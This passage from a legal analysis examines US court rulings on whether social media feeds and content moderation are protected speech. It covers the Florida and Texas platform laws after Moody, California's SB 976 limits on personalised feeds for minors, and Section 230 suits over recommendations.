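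X's practice is now fairly close to Barrett's hypothetical. Grok decides which posts count as spam or violence, and X says a model does most of the ranking. Yet people at X still choose the labels Grok applies, what happens to a labelled post and how many points a reply is worth. These weights are harder to classify, because a rule that gives a reply ten times the value of a like applies to every reader, as Kagan's standards do, but does not condemn any viewpoint. Brown would still call it an editorial philosophy, but the footnote does not settle whether a court should treat it as one.

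Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, thought the majority had moved too fast. In his view, a company that claims an editor's rights should have to prove that it selects what it carries, that its compilation makes some collective point, and that the speech it is forced to carry would change that point. He thought the platforms had not shown this, partly because they had disclosed so little about how their algorithms work. He wondered whether decisions by AI systems that even their makers do not fully understand are as expressive as human ones. He also criticised Kagan for saying nothing about common carriers, and regarded her discussion of the Texas law as non-binding.

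His demand for proof has some merit, because only the outsiders whom Meta lets in can check how much its standards affect the feed. But courts protect newspapers without making them disclose what happens in their editorial meetings, and requiring one collective point would be hard to reconcile with the Court's protection of the parade in *Hurley*.

### Posts for and against

Kagan listed the kinds of post that Texas would have stopped the platforms from suppressing, including posts that support Nazi ideology, advocate terrorism, encourage teenagers to injure themselves or promote phony treatments for diseases. Oldham had dismissed such examples as an "obsession with terrorists and Nazis" that did not show how the law would usually work. But the examples are realistic, because the platforms' existing rules cover such posts and their moderators deal with them every day.

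One post might mourn the victims of a terrorist attack while another praises the killers. House Bill 20 let platforms remove unlawful speech, direct incitement to crime and specific threats of violence against people because of traits such as race or religion. Praise for a past attack usually fits none of these categories. American law protects it unless the speaker intends to cause further violence and is likely to cause it right away. So the platform would have to carry both posts, and it could not demote the second one or cut off its advertising income for praising the killers.

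The platform could instead ban the whole subject. A ban would satisfy the Texas rule because it treats both opinions alike, but it would also remove the mourner's post, news reports and history lessons. To remove terrorist propaganda this way, a company would have to remove posts condemning it as well.

Eating disorders are harder because advice and opinion are difficult to separate. One post explains how to ask a doctor for help, and another argues that starving oneself is a healthy choice and gives tips for hiding it from parents. Even if a platform tried to ban only harmful instructions, it would consider the tips harmful and the medical advice helpful because it disagrees with the second author about whether people should starve themselves. The Supreme Court read viewpoint broadly in *Matal v. Tam* (2017), when it held that the government discriminated by viewpoint in refusing to register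 trademarks that insult people. Texas might persuade a court to read its statute more narrowly, but a company would risk a lawsuit with every deletion.

Ranking produces the strangest result, for example when a feed orders posts by the predicted chance of a like and the reader has been looking at diet videos.

| Post | Chance of a like | Score with no intervention | Score if the company halves posts that promote starvation |
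|---|---|---|---|
| Starving is a healthy choice | 6% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| How to ask a doctor for help | 4% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the company does not intervene, the post promoting starvation ranks first. Texas's House Bill 20 would have allowed this because nobody at the company had acted on an opinion. Halving that post's score would have put the medical advice first but broken the law. A charity for people with eating disorders would have had no complaint under the statute, however low its posts fell.

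Other readers could still push the post down, since on X a predicted report lowers a post's score far more than a predicted like raises it. Ranking posts by readers' reports does not obviously apply the company's viewpoint, although the reports plainly express the readers' viewpoints. Under the Texas rule, a platform might therefore end up enforcing its users' prejudices but not be allowed to enforce its own standards.

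The Texas statute sensibly allowed platforms to give users tools for filtering what they see, at each user's request. A company could carry everything lawful and let readers subscribe to a filter, much as Bluesky's users subscribe to labellers. This is the best version of the neutrality premise, since readers would choose what to filter without the host taking a side. Its weakness is again the unfiltered default, since a teenager hiding an eating disorder is among the least likely to ask for a filter against posts that encourage it.

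Some predictions about House Bill 20 were exaggerated. It would not have forced platforms to accept ordinary spam, fake accounts or nudity, since they can remove all of these without judging anyone's opinion. The law would have done harm when a platform wanted to remove a post because it recommends something terrible. The platform would have had to either carry the post or also silence the people who argue against what it recommends.

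### Florida's order of June 2026

Both cases went back to the judges who had first heard them. In Florida, Judge Robert Hinkle had a fuller record covering six platforms, and each side asked him to rule in its favour without a trial. He denied both requests in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), signed on June 18.

Florida argued that the First Amendment did not apply at all, because algorithms choose what users see in order to keep them on the site. Hinkle accepted that this might describe much of the selection, but he pointed out that people write the standards, build the algorithms that apply them and keep a great deal off the platforms. He stressed that Kagan had protected editorial judgments "influencing" a feed, not only those that fully determine it. The standards of all six platforms at least influenced their feeds,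 so he concluded that the First Amendment applied to their mix of human and automated curation.

This makes the category in the fifth footnote very small. Facebook's standards affect every feed before ranking begins, and any platform that removes posts under written rules could claim the same.

Hinkle also held that the way a platform uses technology matters when a court decides whether a particular regulation is justified. A platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them engaged "might well be subject to significant regulation" that would be unlawful elsewhere. Under this approach, nearly all feeds count as speech, and the degree of automation affects how much protection they get.

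Florida forbade platforms to place posts by or about a candidate ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position than other posts. In his order, Hinkle called compliance with this provision "literally impossible" unless a platform shuts down, since every post in a feed is above or below another. He was describing only that provision, although Techdirt's headline, *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026), applies the phrase to the whole law. A federal judge had in effect accepted the second step of the unavoidability argument, that something must determine the order of posts.

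Florida replied that the provision requires chronological order. Florida's courts could read it that way, and a platform could then obey it, but the rule would favour whichever campaign posted more often. Hinkle considered another reading that would put all candidate posts at the top, but doubted that legislators wanted candidates and their supporters to flood every feed.

He also noticed a contradiction in the state's case. Florida required platforms to apply their standards consistently, which implies that they make judgments, but its lawyers insisted that platforms make none and leave everything to algorithms. He wrote that it would be hard to call a decision inconsistent if a pre-programmed algorithm made it entirely. Other provisions of the statute also required platforms to depart from their standards for candidates and journalists.

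The trade groups still did not win. Hinkle found that much of the law was clearly unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications, but the groups had not proved enough about its other applications. They had added a claim they called as-applied, but he decided that it was partly facial because it covered a whole class of websites instead of one company's. If a single platform had challenged only the vagueness of the consistency and candidate rules, he wrote, it might well have won at once. Suing on behalf of an industry let the groups attack the whole statute in one case, but it has delayed them by years.

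According to Atkins (2026), in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*, Hinkle sent the dispute to a trial without a jury in September, and Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* gives September 8 as the starting date. No verdict appears to have been published as of early December. The parties are still following the parts of the original injunction that the Eleventh Circuit upheld, which block most of the law. The Eleventh Circuit had thought the state could probably require platforms to publish their standards, announce changes to them and tell users how many people saw their posts.

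### The Texas case

The Texas case has moved more slowly. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent it back to Judge Pitman to gather evidence on how each covered service organises, ranks and removes posts. The trade groups added an as-applied claim in January 2025. That August they filed the *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which also challenges part of a 2025 amendment to the law. The timeline in CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech* ends there, and Pitman does not appear to have ruled on the law's scope since. His 2021 injunction remains in place, so Texas has never been able to enforce the ban on viewpoint discrimination for any length of time.

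A facial challenge reverses the usual incentives. The companies want the statute to cover as little as possible, because then nearly everything it covers is a curated feed. *Plaintiffs' Brief Regarding Texas House Bill 20* (2025) therefore argues that the law reaches only large social media sites that engage in expressive curation. The state, by contrast, has a reason to look for harmless things that its law might also regulate. The text of the Texas law favours the companies more than Florida's does. House Bill 20 leaves out email and sites that mainly publish their own material, whereas Florida's definition of a social media platform includes search engines and almost any service that several people can use.

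### How much *Moody* settled

Eric Goldman, the law professor who had followed the *Prager* case, welcomed the ruling. In *Speech Nirvanas*, Goldman (2024) calls Kagan's opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online" and expects it to endanger much of both laws and many others like them. Kosseff (2024), a scholar of internet law, read it to mean that the Court will not set different rules for online and offline speech. Someone who distrusts governments has good reason to share their relief, because a legislature that may correct a feed's political balance can also define balance, and the next legislature may define it differently.

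By contrast, McBrien's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024) argues that the Court treated curation as expressive only when it enforces a platform's content guidelines, so companies would have to show that their other choices are speech too. McBrien is a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group.

McBrien and Hinkle read the same sentences differently. Hinkle asked whether standards influence the feed as a whole. If they do, any interference with the feed needs a justification. On McBrien's reading, a court would look at each choice separately, so removing hate speech could be protected while ranking the remaining posts by predicted clicks might not be. Kagan's text supports both readings. She described the whole feed as the expressive product, but tied the protection to moments when platforms "use their Standards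 and Guidelines" to choose and order posts. McBrien's approach is easier to defend in principle, since one written rule against nudity hardly turns everything else in a feed into an opinion. It is harder to apply, because Meta's software combines a prediction that a post is "problematic" with the chance of a like in a single score. A court has since ruled, in the dispute over California's limits on feeds for minors, that personalisation is not expression.

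Two law professors think that the Court gave the companies too much. Alan Rozenshtein agreed with the first ruling against Florida, but he insisted in *The Real Takeaway From the Enjoining of the Florida Social Media Law* (2021) that the First Amendment does not rule out all regulation of moderation. After *Moody*, he and Kyle Langvardt, whose worries about private censors came up in the discussion of *Prager*, argued together that comparing platforms to newspaper editors can settle a case before anyone asks what a platform does or what its users lose. Most newspaper readers never wrote for the paper, and a rejected letter did not cut its author off from friends and customers. It was therefore easier to treat the editor's freedom and the public's freedom as the same thing in *Tornillo* than it is on Facebook.

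The objection is a strong argument against applying the analogy to everything a platform does. It is a weaker defence of the Florida and Texas laws, as Rozenshtein's own view of the Florida law suggests, because both states were trying to change the balance of opinion. Some conservatives drew a bleaker conclusion. Fitzhenry (2024) wrote in *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media* that "the modern public square is private", and took the decision as bad news for later laws.

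The forecast has been only partly right so far. On October 14, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, which had blocked Florida's rules on candidates, let the state enforce a different law that bans social media accounts for children under 14. According to the Associated Press report in the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law that targets social* (2026), the judges accepted that the ban raises a First Amendment issue but thought it was probably content-neutral. The ban restricts who may have an account, whatever the posts say, rather than telling a company which opinions to carry, so Florida could defend it without showing that a feed can be neutral.

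## California's limits on personalised feeds for minors

Florida bans children under 14 from social media. California's 2024 Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) instead lets minors keep their accounts, but a platform may not give a personalised feed to anyone it knows to be under 18 unless a parent consents.

People who deny that platforms regulate speech often say that a personalised feed only reflects its user. In the lawsuits over SB 976, California makes this argument, because the state can regulate a feed much more easily if the feed isn't expressive. Meta, Google and TikTok reject it, saying that their feeds convey messages of their own. In August 2026 a federal judge sided with the state.

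### What the law restricts

SB 976 calls personalised feeds "addictive feeds". The term covers any part of a website or app that recommends, selects or prioritises several pieces of other users' media based even partly on information that the viewer provided or that is otherwise associated with the viewer or their device. A feed does not have to be hard to stop using to meet this definition, so one that used viewing history to suggest Latin lessons would qualify.

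The exemptions let minors use much of an ordinary service without a parent's consent. A 15-year-old may search for guitar lessons, as long as the platform does not tie the search to her or her phone. She may ask to see a particular guitarist's videos, and move on to the next one in a series if it does not start automatically. Private messages are also exempt. When choosing what to show her, the platform may use her privacy settings, technical information about her device and any signal that she is a minor. But it needs a parent's consent to add videos because she watched similar ones last week.

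The law therefore restricts one input to ranking, information about the individual viewer. Under the definition as written, a platform could still show every teenager the country's most-liked videos, the newest ones, or videos its staff had picked.

Companies must also give parents who consent a tool to limit the child's time on the personalised feed, set to one hour a day by default. The Act set other defaults for minors, including private accounts, no like counts and no notifications at certain hours. Until the end of 2026, these rules protect only users whom a company actually knows to be minors. From January 1, 2027, a company must apply them to everyone it has not "reasonably determined" to be an adult. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was to specify the methods for determining this.

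The legislature cited findings that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and that more than a third use it almost constantly. It also cited a US Surgeon General's report that linked heavy use to worse sleep, depression and self-harm. In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, Masnick objects that the same report found social media helpful to many young people.

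California's law relies on a default setting, as platforms themselves do. If parents change settings as rarely as other users seem to, most teenagers will keep the feed that the legislature prefers. The Act also required companies to report each year how many parents opted out, which would have shown whether this happens, but a court blocked that requirement in December 2024.

### From a platform's message to a user's preferences

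NetChoice sued on behalf of its members in the federal district court in San Jose. Judge Edward Davila also blocked the limits on notifications but let the feed rules stand because NetChoice had not shown that most of the feeds they covered were expressive. Goldman, a law professor who follows these cases, called this a "problematic reading" of *Moody*. The Ninth Circuit put the whole Act on hold while it considered NetChoice's appeal.

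In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld most of Davila's ruling on September 9, 2025, without deciding whether any particular feed is speech. To challenge the whole statute, NetChoice needed evidence about everything it covered, and Nelson, who wrote the opinion, asked whether that included ESPN, Airbnb, a chess site and a virtual pet site. He conceded that current doctrine may make it unrealistic to produce such evidence. NetChoice also could not argue on its members' behalf about their own feeds, because each company's software works differently and a court would have to examine each one.

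Nelson placed algorithms on a spectrum. At one end is an algorithm that promotes a platform's own message, which the First Amendment probably protects because it resembles a newspaper or broadcaster with human editors. At the other end is an algorithm that responds only to what users do online and gives them what they appear to want, which "probably is not expressive". The more closely an algorithm carries out people's editorial directions, the more likely it is to be protected.

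The spectrum usefully treats expression as a matter of degree, but Nelson did not say where a mixed feed should fall or how much editorial direction is enough. Most large feeds are mixed. X's ranking, for instance, combines predictions about the individual reader with filters for spam and gore and a boost for little-known authors.

The panel blocked one more provision, the rule that hid like counts from minors. Under that rule, a platform could show a teenager a post, and presumably say that others had reacted to it, but not how many. Nelson reasoned that the rule was content-based because whether it applied depended on what the platform's description would communicate. California therefore had to show that the rule was the least restrictive way to protect minors' mental health. It could not, because it could have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters instead.

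The judges upheld the rule that minors' accounts are private by default, so that only people connected to them can see their posts. They accepted that the rule affects speech, but found it content-neutral and reasonably suited to reducing the time minors spend seeking strangers' approval. A state can win either because its law does not affect protected speech or because the burden on that speech is justified. Davila's ruling on feeds the following summer relied on the first of these grounds.

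### The feed as a mirror

Because NetChoice could not bring claims about individual feeds, Meta, Google and TikTok sued separately. Meta (2025) claimed in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. All three companies asked Davila to block the feed rules while the cases continued. He refused on August 5, 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

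Davila began by asking whether the feeds express anything. He took the standard from Justice Alito's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Alito wrote that a compilation of other people's speech is protected only if it is "inherently expressive". Alito gave a chronological compilation as an example of one that is not. Davila also cited an older case in which a court ordered the disclosure of part of a government report because a chronological account reflected no point of view.

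TikTok had said the message of its feed was that a video fits the company's values and that the viewer will probably find it informative or entertaining. YouTube had said its message was that the viewer will probably find a video interesting and enriching, and Meta had said its message was that its services reflect people's particular interests. Davila thought these all amounted to telling users that they would find something interesting. But in his view the companies leave that judgement to software that predicts what will keep a person engaged, and he called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

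The companies replied that people build the software and choose its goals. Davila answered that human involvement cannot make a non-expressive message expressive. He adopted a test raised at the hearing, which treats a feed as a statement that the platform is showing the user ____ because they will find it interesting. On this view, editorial judgment means filling in the blank, and the company leaves that to a formula and the user's data. When Meta bans nudity, by contrast, people have filled in the blank with "nudity".

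The order did not end the case. Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and noted that further facts could show the provisions to be unconstitutional.

### Whether moderation and personalisation come apart

*Moody* protects content moderation, so the companies argued that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate. If that were true, a law regulating personalisation would also regulate moderation. Davila examined each company's system and concluded that moderation and personalisation are separate stages.

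The companies first decide which posts are eligible for recommendation. Meta filters out items such as objectionable sexual images, YouTube recommends only videos it has not removed, and TikTok keeps videos that break its rules out of the pool for its main feed. Ranking software then uses each person's data to score the eligible posts for them. SB 976 applies only to this second stage, so a platform that complies can still remove racist posts.

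Davila also thought that the two stages differ in kind, because moderation has a "moral valence". YouTube bans videos that promote voter suppression because it considers them harmful. But it makes no moral judgement when it shows someone a series of cat videos, and it would show the same person dog videos if its data supported that choice.

In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) asks why constitutional protection should depend on moral weight. Masnick points out that publishers of tabloids and pulp fiction choose what will excite their readers, often without any moral view of it, and that courts protect them anyway. Davila cited a Supreme Court decision that the First Amendment protects moral judgments about art and literature, but it does not follow that other judgments are unprotected. He also quoted the *Hurley* parade case, in which the Court said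 that speakers do not need a narrow, easily stated message. The criticism seems right, because a moral judgment is good evidence that somebody meant to say something but should not be a requirement for protection.

Masnick's other objection is that moderation continues during ranking. Meta and YouTube leave some posts up but use the ranking software to recommend them less. Davila had observed that a recommender may promote videos encouraging self-harm even though the company's standards condemn them, and took this to show that moderation and recommendation are different systems. Masnick thinks it shows the opposite, because the company's remedy is to demote those videos in the ranking.

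An invented example helps separate what the statute does from what Davila wrote about it. A company's ranking software multiplies a viewer's predicted interest in each video by a number. Under its written standards, the company has set that number at 0.3 for videos about crash diets and 1 for all others. Without the viewer's data, the software uses the average user's interest instead.

| Video | This girl's predicted interest | Average user's predicted interest | Multiplier | Score with her data | Score without her data |
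|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lesson | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Crash diet | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The crash diet comes last either way, because the company's multiplier does not depend on who is watching. Masnick is right that some moderation happens inside the ranking, but SB 976 leaves that part alone. His point is a stronger objection to Davila's reasoning than to the law. If ranking itself is not expressive, a later law could forbid the multiplier, even though it reflects the kind of moral judgment that Davila said the Constitution protects.

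Some decisions combine a judgment about harm with the use of a minor's history. Suppose a company decides that a girl who has already watched ten diet videos should not be shown more. It cannot act on that decision without consulting her history, which SB 976 appears to forbid unless a parent consents. When the companies argued that the law would hamper their efforts to keep feeds suitable for children, Davila answered that they may still use signals that a user is a minor. Those signals would let them apply the same protections to all minors, but not respond to what this girl has watched. However, a feed that didn't use her data would have been less likely to show her the ten videos.

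### Who fills in the blank

People choose what the software predicts, and their choice changes what the user sees. Suppose the software estimates that a girl has an 80% chance of finishing a cat video and a 20% chance of later calling it worth her time. The figures for a drawing lesson are 40% and 60%. A company that maximises finished videos shows her the cat video, and one that maximises satisfaction shows her the drawing lesson, though both have accurate data about her. YouTube told the court that it optimises for long-term satisfaction, so it has a view about which of a user's interests should count.

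Davila held that setting a goal such as maximum engagement conveys no message on its own. That is easier to accept for a goal that treats all content alike than for some of the weights that companies have used. Facebook, for example, reduced the value of an angry reaction to zero after its research linked that reaction to posts that broke its rules. Davila classed the scoring formula with personalisation, but this change to it seems to have had the moral valence that he found only in moderation. Whether a weight is expressive may therefore depend on why the company chose it, and a court would need evidence about each one.

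Like counts are also hard to fit into the test. Users click, software adds up the clicks, and no executive holds a moral view about the total. Yet the Ninth Circuit gave like counts its strongest protection, and its decisions bind Davila. California could answer that a like count is a statement of fact, while a post's position in a feed uses no words. But the *Hurley* parade used no words either, apart from its banners, and the Court protected the organisers' choice of who marched.

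Masnick argues that a prediction about what someone will like is an opinion, and that much of editing is guessing what readers want. A bookseller who remembers that a customer enjoyed one detective novel and hands over another is speaking. The strongest reply is that the bookseller knows something about both books, whereas Davila thought the companies' software makes its predictions without understanding the content. His order quotes a brief by EPIC and a group of scholars that describes these systems as evaluating users rather than messages. That distinction is likely to weaken as platforms use language models to assess the content of posts, as X already does with Grok.

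Brown quotes the fullest academic defence of Davila's position, a paper in which West, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi treat ranking as mere prediction. They argue that courts protect moderation because it conveys meaning, people can interpret it, and it consists of a discrete set of acts, and that curation falls short of this standard of editorial judgment. Brown thinks that anyone who accepts that corporations have speech rights, and that these cover the choice of moderation rules, can hardly avoid extending them to the choice of a recommendation system, which shapes users' experience just as much.

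He also mentions the opposing worry that companies use the First Amendment for purposes that have little to do with expression. Some have invoked it to sell prescription records or to avoid displaying the full price of an airline ticket. Almost any product reflects somebody's opinion about what customers should have, and if that were enough for First Amendment protection, a great deal of ordinary business regulation would become a dispute about free speech.

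The companies relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs to them. They argued that platforms also use data to tailor a message to its audience. Davila answered that the drug salespeople already had a message, which the data made more persuasive, while a personalised feed can contain anything. The distinction is fair, but a message such as "we think you will enjoy this" depends on knowing something about the person, so a ban on using the data prevents the message altogether.

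The blank test works well for single posts, because YouTube does not vouch for each cat video it recommends. It works less well for the feed as a whole, because a company can have a definite view of what makes a good feed without having an opinion about the subject of each video.

### What teenagers can still find

The companies also argued that the law violates minors' own right to receive information. They cited *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for possessing obscene films at home. Davila distinguished that case partly because it did not concern whether a compilation was expressive. He also pointed out that SB 976 does not remove any content, so minors can still search for any video.

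Masnick rightly calls the first part of this argument circular. The videos in a feed are protected speech no matter who arranged them, so a finding that the arrangement is not speech cannot settle whether viewers have a right to the videos. The point about search is stronger, because a law that leaves every video available restricts viewers much less than a ban does.

But search mainly helps people who know what they want. YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and a girl who has never heard of a drawing technique will not search for it by name. In the example above, the software ranked the drawing lesson first when it used her interests, but far below the cat when it had to use the average user's taste. The lesson's maker also loses an audience. Personalisation helps creators with unusual subjects more than those with popular ones, because it can find the few people who might care.

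In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) makes the users' case for EFF, which filed a brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. Mackey argues that the law takes away tools that young people rely on to use the internet fully, and notes that the litigation has mostly concerned the companies' right to curate. The law lets parents restore the feed, which helps teenagers whose parents agree with them, but it helps less when a teenager wants to learn about something a parent disapproves of, such as another religion.

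Calvert adds that the Supreme Court allows government to keep protected material from minors only in narrow circumstances. But no one has a settled right to have a company's software find material for them, and SB 976 does not single out any subject or opinion.

### Regulating speech without speaking

Davila's conclusion that a personalised feed is not expressive is about its legal classification. The feed can still affect speech, and Davila assumes that it does in his example of self-harm videos. California's case depends on the same assumption, because a feed that did not influence what minors watch would not need a law.

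A design can regulate speech, in the sense of determining whose speech people see, without being speech itself. Chronological order is the clearest example. A court can reasonably say that sorting by time conveys no point of view, yet the experiment on X showed that it changes whose posts people see. Davila's ruling therefore does not refute the argument that every feed must favour someone, because that argument is about effects.

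The word "mirror" is misleading as a description of those effects, because the company's weights and the behaviour of similar users also shape the feed. It is more defensible as legal shorthand, where it means only that the company takes no position on the cats.

SB 976 also regulates speech in this broader sense. It limits which rules platforms may use to order posts for minors, and this moves some authors up and others down. Because it applies regardless of anyone's opinion, it is much less troubling than the Florida and Texas laws, but its effects are still not neutral.

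Masnick's larger fear is that if recommendations are not speech, a government could dictate what companies recommend and perhaps how they order search results. SB 976 exempts search results, but Davila's reasoning would not obviously protect them. The fear is justified for laws like SB 976 that regulate how companies recommend posts, but weaker for laws that target opinions. A rule against recommending posts that criticise the president would punish the people who wrote them for their views, and those people could challenge it even if the feed itself were not speech. The ruling could also weaken the companies' free speech defence when users sue over harm that a recommendation caused, which gives the companies another reason to resist it.

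### Two federal judges, two readings of *Moody*

Seven weeks before Davila's order, Judge Hinkle had ruled in Florida that the First Amendment applies to a feed if the platform's standards influence it at all. Meta made a similar argument to Davila. It said that its standards affect its feeds, so they fall outside the footnote in which Kagan set aside algorithms that respond only to user behaviour. Davila replied that one moderation decision does not make an entire feed expressive. In effect he adopted McBrien's approach of examining each choice separately, as EPIC, where McBrien works, had urged.

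| | Hinkle, Florida | Davila, California |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge examines | The feed as a whole | Each stage in producing it |
| Are personalised feeds speech? | Yes, if the platform's standards influence them | No, on the evidence so far, though the moderation stage can be |
| What automation changes | How much regulation a court will allow | Whether the First Amendment applies at all |

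The statutes explain part of the difference. Florida told platforms how to apply their standards and where to put posts by candidates, whereas SB 976 regulates neither. Hinkle might have upheld SB 976, since he thought a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them engaged could face significant regulation.

Under Hinkle's approach, California would have to justify the limits on feeds, probably under the more lenient test that the Ninth Circuit applied to private accounts, since that court found that the Act as a whole does not depend on content. The state would still need to show that personalised feeds harm minors and that its law addresses the harm without burdening much more speech than necessary. Under Davila's approach, the First Amendment does not require the state to show any of this, and he never had to weigh the evidence on addiction.

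Hinkle's approach seems better suited to feeds that mix prediction with judgment. It would let a well-supported law survive without requiring a judge to say that someone who builds a feed has expressed nothing. But under this approach, even modest rules about data could lead to years of litigation, as Florida's law has.

EPIC (2026) welcomed Davila's ruling for that reason. With 18 law and technology scholars, it had told him that the companies were blurring the line between plainly expressive choices, such as removing hate speech, and functions that maximise engagement whatever the content. EPIC also says whistleblowers and leaked documents showed that companies knew these features were profitable but bad for children. In its view, trade associations had hidden behind sweeping challenges to whole statutes, and the companies began losing once they had to explain how their products work.

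An EPIC summary is too optimistic about the earlier rulings. It says the Ninth Circuit considered ranking by behavioural profiling probably not expressive, but Nelson said this only of algorithms that respond solely to what users do. Meta, Google and TikTok dispute that their feeds fit this description.

### The appeal

The companies appealed and asked Davila to suspend the feed rules during the appeal. He refused on August 21, 2026, finding that they had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported that he also repeated his view that predictive algorithms which show "interesting" content are not protected speech.

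On September 10 the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported. EFF and its partners filed their brief the following week. Bonta responded on October 6 and told the judges that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children in many ways, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

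The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have published a ruling on these filings as of early December 2026, so Davila's order remains in place and California can enforce the limits on feeds. If the court has not ruled by January 1, the duty to determine which users are adults will take effect while the judges are still considering whether the feeds are speech.

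## Lawsuits over recommendations and addictive design

In the California cases, Meta, Google and TikTok argue that their feeds are speech. That argument can cost them money when someone sues over harm a feed has caused. If a company says its feed is its own speech, plaintiffs can reply that Section 230 no longer covers it, because the statute protects services only from liability for what other people post. If the company says the feed is not its speech, it keeps that protection but gives up its constitutional objection to laws like California's.

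Section 230 is usually a more valuable defence than the First Amendment. It ends most lawsuits over a user's post, even if the post is plainly libellous. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of articles, but a newspaper that prints a libel may still have to pay damages. Without Section 230, a company would have to defend itself post by post, often in front of a jury.

### A dangerous video on a child's feed

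In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos. The Supreme Court resolved the case without deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations, and lower courts continued to rule on that question themselves.

In 2021, ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", which dared people to make themselves pass out. She had seen it in a video that TikTok's software placed on her For You page. Her mother sued, and in August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, let her claims over the recommendation go ahead in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The Supreme Court had just treated a curated feed as the platform's own protected expression in *Moody*, so the judges reasoned that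 curating was "first-party speech" under Section 230 too (quoted in Calvert 2026, *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*). The statute covers only information that somebody else provides, so it did not cover TikTok's recommendation. The judges suggested the case might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

The ruling is appealing because TikTok's software picked Nylah to see the video. Its maker did not send it to her, and she did not ask for it.

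Calvert replies that a right to arrange other people's speech does not make that speech the arranger's own. The editor of a poetry anthology expresses a view about which poems are good but did not write them. If one of the poems libelled somebody, the anthology's publisher could be liable, and Section 230 removes that kind of liability for online services. So if TikTok is an editor, it is doing what Congress meant to protect.

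The statute's history supports Calvert. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, was the publisher of its users' posts because it screened some of them. Companies could conclude that it was safer not to moderate at all, and Congress passed Section 230 the next year to overturn the decision. *Anderson* risks restoring that incentive, because a company that demotes dangerous challenges under a written policy has a more expressive feed than one that sorts by time, and so a weaker claim to immunity.

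How far *Anderson* reaches depends on how a court reads *Moody*. Judge Hinkle in Florida thought that the First Amendment applies to a feed if the platform's standards influence it at all. Under that reading, *Anderson* would remove Section 230 immunity for recommendations from almost any company with written rules. Judge Davila in California held that a personalised feed only reflects its user and expresses nothing. If he is right, *Anderson*'s reason for removing the immunity no longer applies, and the ruling against the companies in California would help them keep it in Pennsylvania.

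A platform that loses Section 230 protection can still win its case. In 1987 another federal appeals court threw out a verdict against *Hustler* magazine over the death of a 14-year-old who had copied a dangerous practice described in one of its articles. *Hustler* was plainly the publisher, but the court found that the article had not incited anyone. TikTok could make the same kind of First Amendment argument, but it did not raise one in the appeal.

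### Publishing has always meant choosing

Most appeals courts that have considered recommendations have sided with the companies. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit found that a company is still a publisher when it uses software to match posts with readers' interests. The Fourth Circuit agreed in 2025, in a suit over the murder of nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, and compared Facebook's sorting with an editor's choice of what goes on the front page.

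Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review a Nevada ruling, bases its argument on the text of Section 230. The law says that nobody shall treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of another person's information. Meta argues that "speaker" already covers responsibility for the words, so "publisher" must cover decisions about where, when, for how long and to whom they appear. The law also defines the services it protects to include makers of software that can "pick", "choose" or "organize" content. It would be strange to protect such software and then allow suits over how it chooses content.

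Some judges read "publisher" more narrowly. According to Calvert, Judges Marsha Berzon and Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit wrote separately in *Doe v. Meta Platforms* in April 2026 to suggest that the word should keep its older meaning from libel law. Nelson also placed algorithms on a spectrum of expressiveness in the California case. An editor in 1996 chose one front page for every reader and did not monitor their reading. Calvert objects that a statute about fast-changing technology should not depend on how people published before the internet.

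Showing people posts is also different from introducing them to one another. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann, who dissented in part in *Force*, thought that when Facebook suggests friends and groups it is "proactively creating networks of people", which no newspaper does. That is a good reason to treat friend suggestions separately, but it does little to help someone suing over a video.

The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a page about its brief in a case over the Buffalo shooting, proposes a middle rule. The Institute, which litigates for free speech, would protect recommendations unless the company contributes to the illegality beyond amplifying speech. Companies would stay immune for decisions inseparable from publishing, but not for other harmful design or engineering decisions. This seems the most workable reading of the statute, though courts would have to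 decide which decisions are separable.

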